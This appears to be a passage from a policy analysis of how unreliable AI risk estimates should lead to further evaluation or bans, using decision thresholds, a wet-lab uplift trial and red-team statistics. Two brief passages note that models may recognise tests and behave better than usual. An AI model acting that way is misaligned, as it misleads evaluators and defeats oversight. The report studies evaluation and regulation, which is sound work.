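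The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The pooled results suggested that AI help makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

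The trial provides some evidence that mid-2025 models had not reached the level in Righetti's scenario, which requires AI to enable an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make an influenza virus. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the trial's two groups runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The comparison is loose because Righetti's scenario concerns influenza and the trial's participants had only eight weeks.

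The trial by Hong and colleagues cannot show whether a 2026 model is above or below a risk threshold. Developers have released more capable models since the trial, and nobody can infer their effect from results for older ones. The interval is too wide to classify even the models tested. If a regulator set the limit at a doubling of novices' success on a typical task, those models could be on either side of it.

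The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The researchers made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting it into separate tasks. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and a determined attacker might make better use of the tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

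Even a clear result would not translate directly into an estimate of harm. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. The median forecast for a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in laboratory success only about doubled the estimated risk.

### Random error, bias and the wrong model

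Random error scatters estimates around the right answer, and more data reduces the scatter. Halving the width of the interval in the wet-lab trial would take about four times as many participants, or roughly 600 people. Larger expert panels help in the same way, as long as their members do not all make the same mistake.

If forecasters err in the same direction, their combined estimate is biased, and adding more people only increases confidence in the wrong number. Before the trial's results came out, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%, while virologists expected 30% and 40%. All three groups of forecasters overestimated how well novices would do.

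The most accurate group varied by question. Superforecasters came closer on both success rates, but their medians imply that AI help would double the success rate. The virologists' medians imply an increase of about a third, which is closer to the pooled estimate of 1.4 times the unaided rate. For marginal risk, the increase matters more than the starting level. With only 17 virologists and one trial, the evidence is too limited to prefer the specialists, but it is a reason not to dismiss them.

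Researchers can correct for bias by comparing estimates with known results and adjusting for the difference. Murray and colleagues used human experts' estimates as the benchmark and found that their simulated experts tended to give lower figures, although the humans could be wrong too. Simulating experts can also introduce bias. In two of the nine cyber scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to current AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to simulated experts that replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the average.

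An estimate can also rest on a wrong model of how harm occurs. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on risks with very low probabilities and very high stakes. They point out that an analyst's figure is only the probability of disaster if the analysis is sound. The overall probability has to include the possibility that it is not:

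P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analyst estimates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analyst's model is flawed and the risk is really one in a thousand. The sound case contributes 0.99 in a million and the flawed case contributes 10 in a million, so the overall risk is about 11 in a million. If more careful work within the same model lowered the analyst's estimate to one in ten million, the overall risk would still be about 10 in a million.

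The chance that an estimate is too high would not balance this out. If there were a 1% chance that the estimate was flawed and the true risk was zero, the overall figure would fall only from 1 to 0.99 in a million. The argument therefore mainly undermines very low estimates. If the estimate is 1%, a 1% chance that it is flawed and the true risk is 10% raises the total only to 1.09%.

The 1% chance of a flaw and the one-in-a-thousand risk are themselves judgements, because an analyst who knew exactly what was wrong with the model would have corrected it. The argument gives a good reason to distrust a tiny estimate, but it doesn't show how much to raise it.

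Estimates of biological risk may have such a flaw. Righetti's scenario and the wet-lab trial are both based on the assumption that hands-on skill is a major barrier. NTI's *Risky Business* describes automated laboratories that remove the need for years of hands-on training. If attackers could use these laboratories, even a large trial of novices doing lab work by hand would measure a barrier that no longer mattered much.

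An assessment's conclusion can also depend on which technology it examines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) contrasts two assessments of biological misuse. The US National Academies studied specialised biological design tools and found that they could not yet produce pandemic pathogens on their own. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied mainly language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert-level performance in biology. Both could be right, but a policymaker who read only one assessment might judge the problem much more or less urgent depending on which one it was.

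If a risk model omits a route to harm, separate teams building their own models might find it, but more participants or better-calibrated forecasters would not. Murray and colleagues suggest something similar for their reviewers, who may have anchored on the finished models they received. They also acknowledge that their method cannot handle entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack.

### Capability tests are easier, but they also err

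Koessler and colleagues consider the results of capability evaluations significantly less uncertain than risk estimates, but test scores can still mislead.

Evaluators may underestimate what a model can do. A model might complete 40% of the tasks after a simple prompt but 70% with search tools and several attempts, so whether it crosses a 60% capability threshold depends on the evaluator's effort. Tests also become saturated when models complete nearly every task, and the score then no longer separates a model just above the threshold from one far beyond it. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

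These problems tend to make a model look safer than it is, but tests can also exaggerate the danger. The models in the wet-lab trial had done well on biology benchmarks but gave novices little measurable help in completing the work. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because experts write the benchmark questions. A novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer, and the models in the trial often gave wrong DNA sequences. Because tests can err in either direction, evaluators cannot correct for the errors by always adjusting scores the same way.

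### Checking estimates against outcomes

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research available at the time and found it early-stage, often speculative, and limited in methods and transparency. Analysts have since published models that show every assumption, and readers can change the inputs to Righetti's model in an online calculator. A trial with 153 participants was also a large advance, because earlier hands-on laboratory studies were short or had ten or fewer participants.

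Expert surveys have also grown. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for each risk, which let them express uncertainty instead of giving a single figure. But the scale's "severe" level ends at $10 billion in financial losses and its "catastrophic" level starts at $100 billion, so a regulator with a threshold of $50 billion could not determine the relevant probability from the answers.

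The forecasts of the wet-lab trial's results come closest to being a check against outcomes, but they concerned only one step towards harm. When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. But the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so their estimates may have converged without becoming more accurate.

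Nobody appears to have checked an estimate of catastrophic risk from AI against how often the catastrophe occurs, and for rare events doing so may take decades. If the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15%, the chance of ten years without one is 98.5%, and if the yearly risk is 1%, that chance is still about 90%. Ten years without such an epidemic would therefore do little to show which estimate was right. Righetti also cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, but a single outcome could not show whether that figure was right.

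Jackson and colleagues still listed validation among the open problems in AI risk modelling in September 2026. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which happen often enough to be counted. Cyber risk estimates are best suited to this, since criminals attack firms every year. But victims often conceal attacks, and ransom payments vary widely from year to year, so it could take several years to tell a bad estimate from an unusual year.

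## When does an uncertain estimate justify more evaluation, and when a ban?

Doctors often have to choose between starting treatment, doing nothing, and ordering a test that may be wrong, before they know whether a patient is ill. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) calculates how likely a disease has to be for each choice to make sense. The same calculation works for an AI model that may be too risky to release, with a dangerous model in place of the disease, withholding the model in place of treatment, and further evaluation in place of the test.

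### Deploying, withholding or testing first

Call a model dangerous if its true risk is above the threshold, and safe if its true risk is below. The best choice then depends on six quantities:

- p, the probability that the model is dangerous
- H, the loss from deploying a dangerous model
- B, the loss from withholding a safe model
- c, the cost of testing, including delay
- s, the chance that the test flags a dangerous model
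- t, the chance that the test clears a safe model

The expected losses are:

- Deploy: pH
- Withhold: (1 − p)B
- Test, and deploy only if the test clears the model: c + p(1 − s)H + (1 − p)(1 − t)B

Testing always leads to a loss of c, plus H if the test misses a dangerous model or B if it flags a safe one.

Suppose that deploying a dangerous model causes a loss of H = 99, withholding a safe one causes a loss of B = 1, and running a test causes a loss of 0.1. If no test is available, deploying is better than withholding only when 99p < 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model is dangerous. This means p must be below 1%. In general, p must be below B/(B + H).

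Now suppose evaluators have a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones. If p is 1%, deploying and withholding each have an expected loss of 0.99. Testing first has an expected loss of about 0.40, made up of 0.1 from running the test, 0.099 from dangerous models it misses, and 0.198 from safe models it flags. Leaving out the 0.1, the test reduces the expected loss by about 0.69. This reduction is the test's value of information, the largest loss from running the test that would be worth accepting.

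The test is worth less as p moves away from 1% in either direction. Testing is better than deploying when p is above (c + (1 − t)B) / (sH + (1 − t)B), and better than withholding when p is below (tB − c) / ((1 − s)H + tB). *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives equivalent formulas for medicine, where the test's cost includes any harm it does to the patient. The table shows the results for three tests.

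| Accuracy of the test | Deploy at once | Test first | Withhold at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.9, t = 0.8 | p below 0.34% | p from 0.34% to 6.5% | p above 6.5% |
| s = 0.6, t = 0.6 | p below 0.84% | p from 0.84% to 1.24% | p above 1.24% |
| s = 0.5, t = 0.5 | p below 1% | never | p above 1% |

When s = t = 0.5, the test is no more informative than a coin toss, so it would be worthless even if it were free.

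A good test can also be pointless if p is high enough. If p is 10%, a clear result from the 90%/80% test lowers it only to about 1.4%. That is still above 1%, so the developer should withhold the model whatever the test shows. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* makes the same point about sick children in Burkina Faso. Malaria can kill young children and treatment is fairly cheap, so where the disease is common and no test exists, fever alone justifies treatment, and a test is worth using only if its result could change that decision.

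### A weak estimate and a weak test have opposite effects

Further testing can be more valuable when the first estimate is unreliable. Suppose that 1% of new models are dangerous and a developer's initial evaluation is right 99% of the time for both dangerous and safe models. A flag then raises p, the probability that the model is dangerous, to 50%, and a clear result lowers it to 0.01%. Both are far outside the range in which the 90%/80% test is worth running (0.34% to 6.5%), so the developer can act immediately.

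If the initial evaluation is right only 60% of the time, a flag raises p to about 1.5% and a pass lowers it to about 0.67%. Both values are inside the range, so the developer should run the better test whatever the initial result.

But if the only follow-up test is also right just 60% of the time, its range is 0.84% to 1.24%, and neither result falls inside it. The developer should then withhold the flagged model and deploy the cleared one, even though the evidence for both decisions is poor.

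This example assumes that the two evaluations make independent errors. If both use the same questions or the same mistaken account of how an attack would happen, the follow-up will often repeat the original mistake, so it adds less information than its accuracy suggests.

The size of the testing range depends on how much a result changes the odds. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives the medical thresholds this way. With the 90%/80% test, a flag multiplies the odds of danger by 4.5 (0.9/0.2), and a clear result divides them by 8 (0.8/0.1). If the test had no cost, it would be worth running whenever a result could move p across the 1% line, which is possible when p is between about 0.22% and 7.5%. The cost of 0.1 narrows this range to 0.34% to 6.5%.

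Evaluators can also change s and t by moving the pass mark. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating a test's accuracy as fixed makes testing look less useful than it is, because the best pass mark depends on p. Suppose a stricter pass mark lets the test flag 98% of dangerous models but clear only 50% of safe ones. Testing would then be better than withholding for p up to about 16%, compared with 6.5% before. More safe models would fail, but a pass would be much stronger evidence that a model is safe.

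### How accurate AI evaluations might be

The value of further scrutiny depends on how well real evaluations distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security vendor's research lab, calculates this for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output.

Many red-team tests use a fixed set of prompts, such as AdvBench, a popular set of 520. If a model produces harmful output once in 10,000 prompts, there is a 95% chance that all 520 responses will be harmless. If evaluators flag a model only when they see harmful output, s is therefore about 5%. Suppose safe models produce harmful output half as often, which makes t about 97%. With the losses and cost used above, the test is then not worth running at any value of p.

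Kaur considers such tests much more useful for common harms. If a dangerous model produces harmful output once in 100 prompts, it has only a 0.5% chance of giving 520 harmless responses, so a clean result is strong evidence of safety. But a model with half that rate would also fail about 93% of the time. If that model counts as safe, t is only 7%, and the test is again not worth running. Evaluators could improve the test by allowing a few harmful responses before flagging a model.

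Skilled testers who adapt their attacks can learn more from fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If dangerous models misbehave once in 1,000 prompts and safe ones half as often, one failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless responses. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, it barely separates the two groups and would not be worth running, given the losses assumed in the example. A high success rate therefore does not show that a red-team test is useful.

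To measure s, evaluators can run the test on a model they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability. This measurement could still overstate s, because the model under review might recognise the test and behave better than usual. Evaluators can also overcount their evidence. If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each on the previous response, Kaur counts that as one trial rather than 100.

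Kaur also uses the ratio of losses to decide how much evidence is required. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, evaluators need 915 harmless responses for a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, they need about 92,000. When harms are rare and catastrophic, evaluators who must carry out "further evaluation" may therefore need more evidence than a fixed set of prompts can realistically provide.

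### Safety margins, and the models just below the threshold

Engineers have a similar problem when they measure a part whose size is close to a legal limit. OIML, an intergovernmental organisation that harmonises measurement rules, reproduces the international guide JCGM 106 in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). The guide covers how to decide whether an item meets a limit when the measurement is uncertain. If the measured value is right at the limit and errors are symmetrical, accepting the item and rejecting it each have about a 50% chance of being wrong.

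This applies equally to estimates just above and just below the limit. Suppose the limit is the earlier hypothetical 0.1 percentage points of added risk, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 12 in either direction. An estimate of 0.11 points then leaves a 47% chance that the true risk is below the limit, and an estimate of 0.09 points leaves a 47% chance that it is above. Even an estimate of 0.05 points leaves a chance of about one in three that the model is over the limit.

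A rule that requires scrutiny only above 0.1 points would catch some false positives but no false negatives, because evaluators would re-examine only the models that failed. To find dangerous models that look safe, a regulator has to require scrutiny of some models below the threshold.

Engineers handle uncertainty near a legal limit by setting a stricter acceptance limit. The safety margin between the two, called a guard band, is commonly twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement. If errors follow a normal distribution, at most 2.3% of items measured exactly at the acceptance limit will break the legal limit, and the chance is lower for items measured further inside it.

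An equivalent margin for the AI estimate would be so large that the regulator could accept only estimates up to about 0.005 points, a twentieth of the limit. With the margin of 0.04 points from an earlier example, the regulator could accept an estimate of 0.06 points, but a model with that estimate has a 37% chance of being over the limit.

The right margin depends on the losses as well as the uncertainty. If H and B are equal, the regulator should accept any model that is more likely safe than dangerous, and needs no margin. If H is 99 times B, the regulator should accept a model only if p is below 1%, which requires an estimate below about 0.003 points. If analysts could narrow their uncertainty from a factor of 12 to a factor of 3, the regulator could accept estimates up to about 0.02 points and still keep p below 1%. Koessler and colleagues recommend larger margins for harms that are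 more consequential and harder to reverse.

When an estimate is right at the threshold, p is about 50%, and the 90%/80% test is worth running only if deploying a dangerous model is less than six times as bad as withholding a safe one. If the ratio is higher, the model should stay off the market. A test that flagged 99% of dangerous models would raise that limit to 60 times. So if the harm is catastrophic and the threshold has no safety margin, it makes sense to scrutinise a model that crosses it only if the follow-up test is extremely good. If the regulator has set the threshold with a large safety margin, a model that has just crossed it may still be quite unlikely to be dangerous, and an ordinary test could be worthwhile.

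Two assumptions behind these figures may not hold for AI. JCGM 106 assumes that measurements are already corrected for known bias, so the margin covers only the remaining uncertainty. The calculation also leaves out how many models are near the limit. If almost all new models are far below it, an estimate slightly above it is more likely to be a false alarm than calculated.

### Can an unreliable estimate justify a ban?

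Koessler and colleagues oppose strict bans based on risk estimates because the estimates are unreliable, but an unreliable estimate is no better a reason to deploy a model than to withhold it. If the best estimate of p is 3% and there is no useful test, the expected loss is 2.97 from deploying and 0.97 from withholding. These losses are the same whether the 3% came from years of data or a rough guess, as long as it is the average of what the analysts consider plausible. For example, if they think p is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the expected losses are the same as if they were certain it was 3%.

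The argument works if the person who wants to restrict something has to prove the danger. JCGM 106 gives the example of police who enforce a 100 km/h speed limit but issue a ticket only if the radar shows at least about 107 km/h, so that they can be 99.9% sure the driver was speeding. This makes sense if ticketing an innocent driver is about 999 times as bad as letting a speeding driver go. A regulator who applied the same standard to AI would have to think that withholding a safe model was about 999 times as bad as deploying a dangerous one, which is hard to defend when the possible harm is an epidemic.

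The argument also works if estimates tend to exaggerate the risk, since the true p is then lower than the stated one. But it is most convincing when a good follow-up test is available. If p is 3%, testing with the 90%/80% test has an expected loss of about 0.59, compared with 0.97 for withholding, so a ban that prevented anyone from running the test and acting on the result would be a mistake.

JCGM 106 has an example of such a two-stage rule. Nandrolone, a steroid banned as a growth promoter in farm animals, occurs naturally in some of them, so regulators set a limit of 2.00 micrograms per litre. A laboratory treats a sample as suspect and sends it for a confirmation test only if the reading is at least 2.37. This protects farmers from false accusations, but the laboratory takes no further action on a reading of 2.2, even though the sample is probably over the limit. A regulator worried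 about catastrophic harm from AI would want the trigger for a second test below the limit.

### Irreversible harm and precaution

The case for firm limits described earlier rests on the precautionary argument that society should not wait for reliable estimates before preventing catastrophic and irreversible harm. Greater harm means a higher H in the calculation. If H is 9,999 instead of 99, deploying without a test makes sense only if p is below 0.01%. With the 90%/80% test, the developer should withhold the model whenever p is above about 0.07%. If p is 1%, a test that clears 80% of safe models would have to flag more than 99.3% of dangerous ones to be worth running. The calculation therefore supports the precautionary argument when the possible harm is enormous, p is not tiny and no very good test is available.

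The precautionary argument supports a ban less clearly if withholding a model could also lead to disaster. A model that could help terrorists make a virus might also help scientists make a vaccine. Anyone who treats a small chance of catastrophe as decisive has to consider the chance of catastrophe from withholding the model as well as from deploying it. The argument therefore works only if there is some reason to think that deploying is much more likely than withholding to cause an irreversible loss.

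Irreversibility is a better argument for a temporary ban than for a permanent one, because a developer can release a withheld model next year but cannot take back published model weights. Suppose that waiting a year would mean a loss of 0.2 and would reveal for certain whether the model was dangerous. With H at 99, waiting would be better than deploying immediately if p was above about 0.2%, and better than withholding the model permanently if p was below 80%. A conditional ban makes sense in this wide range, as long as someone uses the year to find out whether the model is dangerous. Otherwise, the delay brings no benefit and the regulator faces the same decision again.

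### The cost of delay

Further scrutiny and bans can both keep a useful model from the public. If p is 0.1%, the expected loss is about 0.1 from deploying and about 0.31 from using the 90%/80% test first. Testing every model, including those almost certainly safe, would therefore do more harm than good in this example.

A test can also take so long that the benefits lost to delay outweigh the reduction in risk. At a p of 1%, the 90%/80% test reduces the expected loss by 0.69, before subtracting those lost benefits. If each month of testing means 0.1 in lost benefits, the test is worthwhile only if it takes less than about seven months. The monthly loss depends on how the model would be used. A company that starts using a better coding assistant three months late has lost little, but some patients may not survive a three-month delay to a new treatment. If a developer expects to replace its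 model within a year, six months of testing would use up half of the model's useful life.

These losses are difficult to measure. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators worked out how much benefit would justify the risk of one death. The regulators took the ratio from aviation, which has good accident statistics, and used company revenue to represent the benefits to society. Revenue could be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

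A developer's losses can also differ greatly from society's. A company loses revenue when it delays a model, but other people suffer most of the harm from an epidemic. If the company bears all the losses from delay and only a tenth of the harm, it would expect to lose less by deploying without a test up to a p of about 9%, rather than 1%.

Competition makes the effects of delay harder to judge. If there is an 80% chance that a rival will soon release a model that would cause the same harm, withholding this one prevents only a fifth of the expected harm. H falls from 99 to about 20, and the line between deploying and withholding rises from 1% to nearly 5%. But the rival can reason the same way, and Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

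### When nobody can state the numbers

The calculation needs values for p and H, and for the worst AI risks nobody knows either with much confidence. Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about would-be attackers and weak points in society's defences.

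A regulator may need only a rough range for p. Suppose experts agree only that p is between 0.1% and 5%. With H at 99, the expected loss could be as high as 4.95 from deploying and about 1 from withholding. The 90%/80% test would keep the expected loss below 0.8 anywhere in the range, so a cautious regulator could choose testing without settling on a value for p. If the only available test were right 60% of the time, the expected loss from testing could reach about 2.5, and withholding would be the safer choice.

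If p could be anything from 0 to 100%, a regulator who wants to limit the worst expected loss should always withhold the model, because H is larger than B. But by the same reasoning, the regulator should ban any product whose risk nobody had estimated, even a spelling checker. To avoid banning almost everything, the regulator has to judge, at least roughly, which dangers are plausible.

H has no agreed value either. Even for the well-defined case of an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report thresholds from different industries and countries that range from a yearly probability of one in a million to one in 100 billion. Differences in benefits and safety costs explain some of this variation, but an AI regulator still has no obvious standard to copy.

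The calculation also treats every model over the threshold as equally harmful. A model that adds 0.11 points of risk is hardly worse than one that adds 0.09, while one that adds 3 points is far worse than both. The margins above are therefore too strict if most of the models wrongly approved would be only slightly over the threshold.

Finally, p and H may rise together. *The threshold model revisited* examines medical decisions in which probabilities and losses depend on each other. In AI, a more capable model might be both more likely to be dangerous and more harmful if it was. Suppose two cases are equally likely: p is 0.5% and H is 50, or p is 1.5% and H is 150. The expected loss is the average of 0.25 and 2.25, which is 1.25. An analyst who averaged p and H separately and then multiplied them would get 1, understating the expected loss by a fifth.

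## Which response is harder for a developer to get round?

The calculations above assume that the people who estimate the risk and run the tests want the right answer. But the developer often does this work itself, and it earns money only if it releases the model. Under a strict ban, a high estimate stops the release, so the developer has a reason to produce a low one. If the response is further scrutiny and the review is lenient, a high estimate only delays the release.

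### Producing a low estimate

Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the result they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility". Small adjustments are enough. Suppose an honest estimate of 0.3 percentage points is the product of five factors, and the limit is 0.1 points. If the developer's analysts lower each factor by a fifth, the estimate falls to 0.098 points (0.3 × 0.8⁵) and the model passes. When each factor could be three times too high or too low, an outsider could hardly call any of these adjustments unreasonable. Even honest analysts might produce this result, by looking harder for mistakes when the estimate is above the limit than when it is below.

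This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to hit a target for it. Capability thresholds have the same weakness. If a model has to refuse 19 out of 20 dangerous questions on a benchmark, the developer can train it to refuse those questions without making it refuse similar ones. A regulator could look for estimates that cluster just below the limit, but with only a few frontier models a year, a pattern would take a long time to appear.

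A company can also truthfully say it is below a threshold without telling the public how close it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic told the public AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. A private version of its report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

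Nothing in this account shows that Anthropic lowered its figure on purpose, but outsiders can read the same evidence differently. Ajeya Cotra of METR later wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi about AI systems that improve themselves, quotes her comment.

### Does scrutiny make honesty cheaper?

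Suppose releasing a model is worth 100 to the developer, and a review would reduce this to 95 by delaying the launch. Under a strict ban, a developer that honestly reports an estimate of 0.3 points loses the full 100. Under a scrutiny rule with a review that every model passes, it loses only 5, so it has little reason to understate the figure.

But a review that every model passes does not protect anyone. If the review stops half of the models it covers, a developer that estimates the risk honestly loses 52.5 on average, and if it stops 80% of them, the developer loses 81. The temptation to understate the risk therefore grows with the chance that the review will block the release, and a serious review creates almost as much temptation as a ban.

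Defenders of a ban can reply that a developer who estimates the risk honestly need not give up the launch, because it can add safeguards and estimate the risk again. If adequate safeguards cost 15, the developer loses only that amount. However, it then has a reason to exaggerate how well the safeguards work. This may be hard to detect, because a small exaggeration could be enough. In the earlier example based on Righetti's figures, the result depended on whether safeguards stopped 80% or 90% of attackers.

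A better defence of scrutiny is that a review does not have to depend on the developer's estimate. A regulator could review every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, which is much harder to understate than risk. A false alarm would then cost the developer 5. Compute is too crude a measure to justify a ban, because a false alarm would cost the developer 100 and deprive the public of a safe model.

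If the developer's own estimate triggers the review, scrutiny is easier to get round than a ban. The developer can keep the estimate low and avoid the review, or accept the review and try to influence it by choosing the tests, the reviewers and the information they see. A lenient review can also be hard to detect, because outsiders can recalculate an estimate if they have the inputs but cannot easily check a judgement that the benefits of a release outweigh the remaining risk.

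### Rules, standards and promises

Legal scholars have studied a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by timing, since lawmakers settle what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator settles what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more time and money to create, and standards take more to interpret and apply. But people are more likely to behave as the law intends if they can work out, without much time or expense, what it means for their plans, which is often easier with a rule.

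A strict ban resembles a rule, and open-ended scrutiny resembles a standard. A standard might be cheaper for frontier AI, because a detailed rule would apply to only a few models. But a regulator who judges each case afterwards relies on the developer for much of the evidence, including the cost of a delay, which the developer has a reason to exaggerate.

A ban based on a risk estimate is only partly a rule, because the regulator fixes the limit and the consequence in advance but the estimate comes later and involves a great deal of judgement. A developer and a regulator could argue for months about whether a model adds 0.08 or 0.3 points of risk. Kaplow separates the timing of a law from its level of detail. A rule can therefore include exceptions, and a regulator can write parts of a review in advance, such as the tests and the pass marks.

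Fixing the limit in advance makes it harder for a developer to justify a release it already wants. Suppose a team has spent a year on a model, and the risk estimate comes out at 0.15 points. Without a limit, the team can look for reasons to accept that risk, such as a rival's model being nearly as dangerous or the benefits being unusually large. These reasons may be true, but the team probably won't search as hard for reasons to hold the model back. If a limit of 0.1 already applies and determines the decision, these arguments no longer matter, and the team can only dispute the estimate or reduce the risk.

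A limit has this effect only if the company keeps to it. A company may sincerely plan never to release a model above the limit, then prefer to release one when the time comes. Economists call this a commitment problem. Suppose the company would lose trust worth 20 units by breaking its promise. It would hold back a model worth 15 units but release one worth 100. Self-imposed bans are therefore weakest for the most valuable models, which may also be the most capable and dangerous. A legal penalty larger than the value of the release would change the company's choice.

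A company can also avoid breaking its promise by rewriting it first. Any fixed limit will sometimes stop a safe model. Under the uncertainty assumed earlier, a model with an estimate of 0.11 points has a 47% chance of being under the 0.1-point limit. The company can see the customers and revenue it would lose by holding the model back, while the harm the rule might prevent is hypothetical. The people applying the rule can then argue, sometimes correctly, that it is outdated.

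Obsolete's *Exclusive: Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes one such change. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. It revised the policy in October 2024 and released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later said its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests originally promised. In 2026, Anthropic also dropped a broader pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

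A company has less reason to rewrite a policy that requires further scrutiny than one that imposes a strict ban, because a safe model can still be deployed after scrutiny. But the company can be lenient with one model after another without changing the policy. When a company rewrites a rule, outsiders can at least compare the two versions. A regulator could make rewriting less useful by applying any change only to models whose training has not yet begun.

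### Testing until the model passes

Suppose a test catches a dangerous model nine times in ten, and the developer may repeat the test until the model passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a dangerous model passes at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten attempts, the chance rises to about 65%.

The table compares several ways of using the results, assuming that the test also clears 80% of safe models each time.

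| Requirement | Dangerous model passes | Safe model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a single test | 10% | 80% |
| Pass at least one of five | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Pass at least three of five | 0.9% | 94% |
| Pass all five | 0.001% | 33% |

Repeating a test is useful if every result counts. For example, requiring three passes out of five identifies both dangerous and safe models more reliably than a single test. Repetition becomes a problem when the developer can ignore the failures.

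Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous before testing. Passing a single test would reduce this to about 0.65%, which is below the 1% line for deployment in the earlier example. But if the developer reports only the best of five results, a pass reduces it only to 2.1%, and the model should not be deployed. A regulator who doesn't know about the other four attempts would wrongly allow it to be deployed.

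The 41% figure assumes that errors are independent from one attempt to the next. Putting the same questions to an unchanged model will often give much the same result, so five attempts may add little to the chance of a false pass. But a developer could keep changing the prompts, the scoring method or the time limit until the model passes. It could also train the model on the test questions, and then even a pass on the first attempt would mean little.

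A scrutiny rule has to name the tests and pass marks before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a developer with five tests to choose from can pick the one its model passes. The rule also has to limit retests, since a dangerous model will eventually pass an imperfect test if the errors are independent and the developer can keep trying. The developer also has to report every result, including those from tests it abandoned or ran privately, because the regulator cannot interpret a pass without knowing how many attempts there were.

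A limit on retests should allow a developer to fix a problem and try again. But a developer could make a trivial change and claim to have a new model. To prevent this, the rule could require the developer to explain the change and its expected effect before the retest, and evaluators could use new questions.

The rule also needs a default for unclear results. The wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a developer may release a model unless a trial shows it is dangerous, it has a reason to run a small trial like this one, which a model that doubled the odds would pass about 64% of the time. If the developer instead has to show that the model is below the limit, an inconclusive trial does not help it, so it has a reason to pay for a larger one.

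This puts the burden of proof on the developer and turns further scrutiny into a conditional ban. The rule then has to specify how much evidence is enough, since no trial can prove that a model adds no risk. Otherwise, a hostile reviewer could block every release by continually asking for more tests.

### Who should estimate, and who should decide?

Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor could estimate how much a model helps with ideas, and others could cover acquiring, magnifying, formulating and releasing the weapon. In the five-factor example, if only one assessor lowered their figure by a fifth, the overall estimate would fall from 0.3 to 0.24 points and the model would still fail.

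This makes it harder to aim for a particular total, but it does not remove the bias if every assessor knows that the client wants a low number. Someone also has to choose the scenario and combine the figures, and if the developer does this, it can still leave out a dangerous route to harm. Separate assessors may also miss connections between steps, such as when one AI system helps an attacker with all of them.

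Koessler and colleagues also suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates or make their own. Either would take a lot of effort and expertise. The developer could sensibly provide access to the model and its test results, outside assessors could use these and the government's intelligence about attackers to estimate the risk, and the regulator could then decide. Requiring the regulator's permission for release would keep the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a veto would leave the regulator to make the case for stopping the release.

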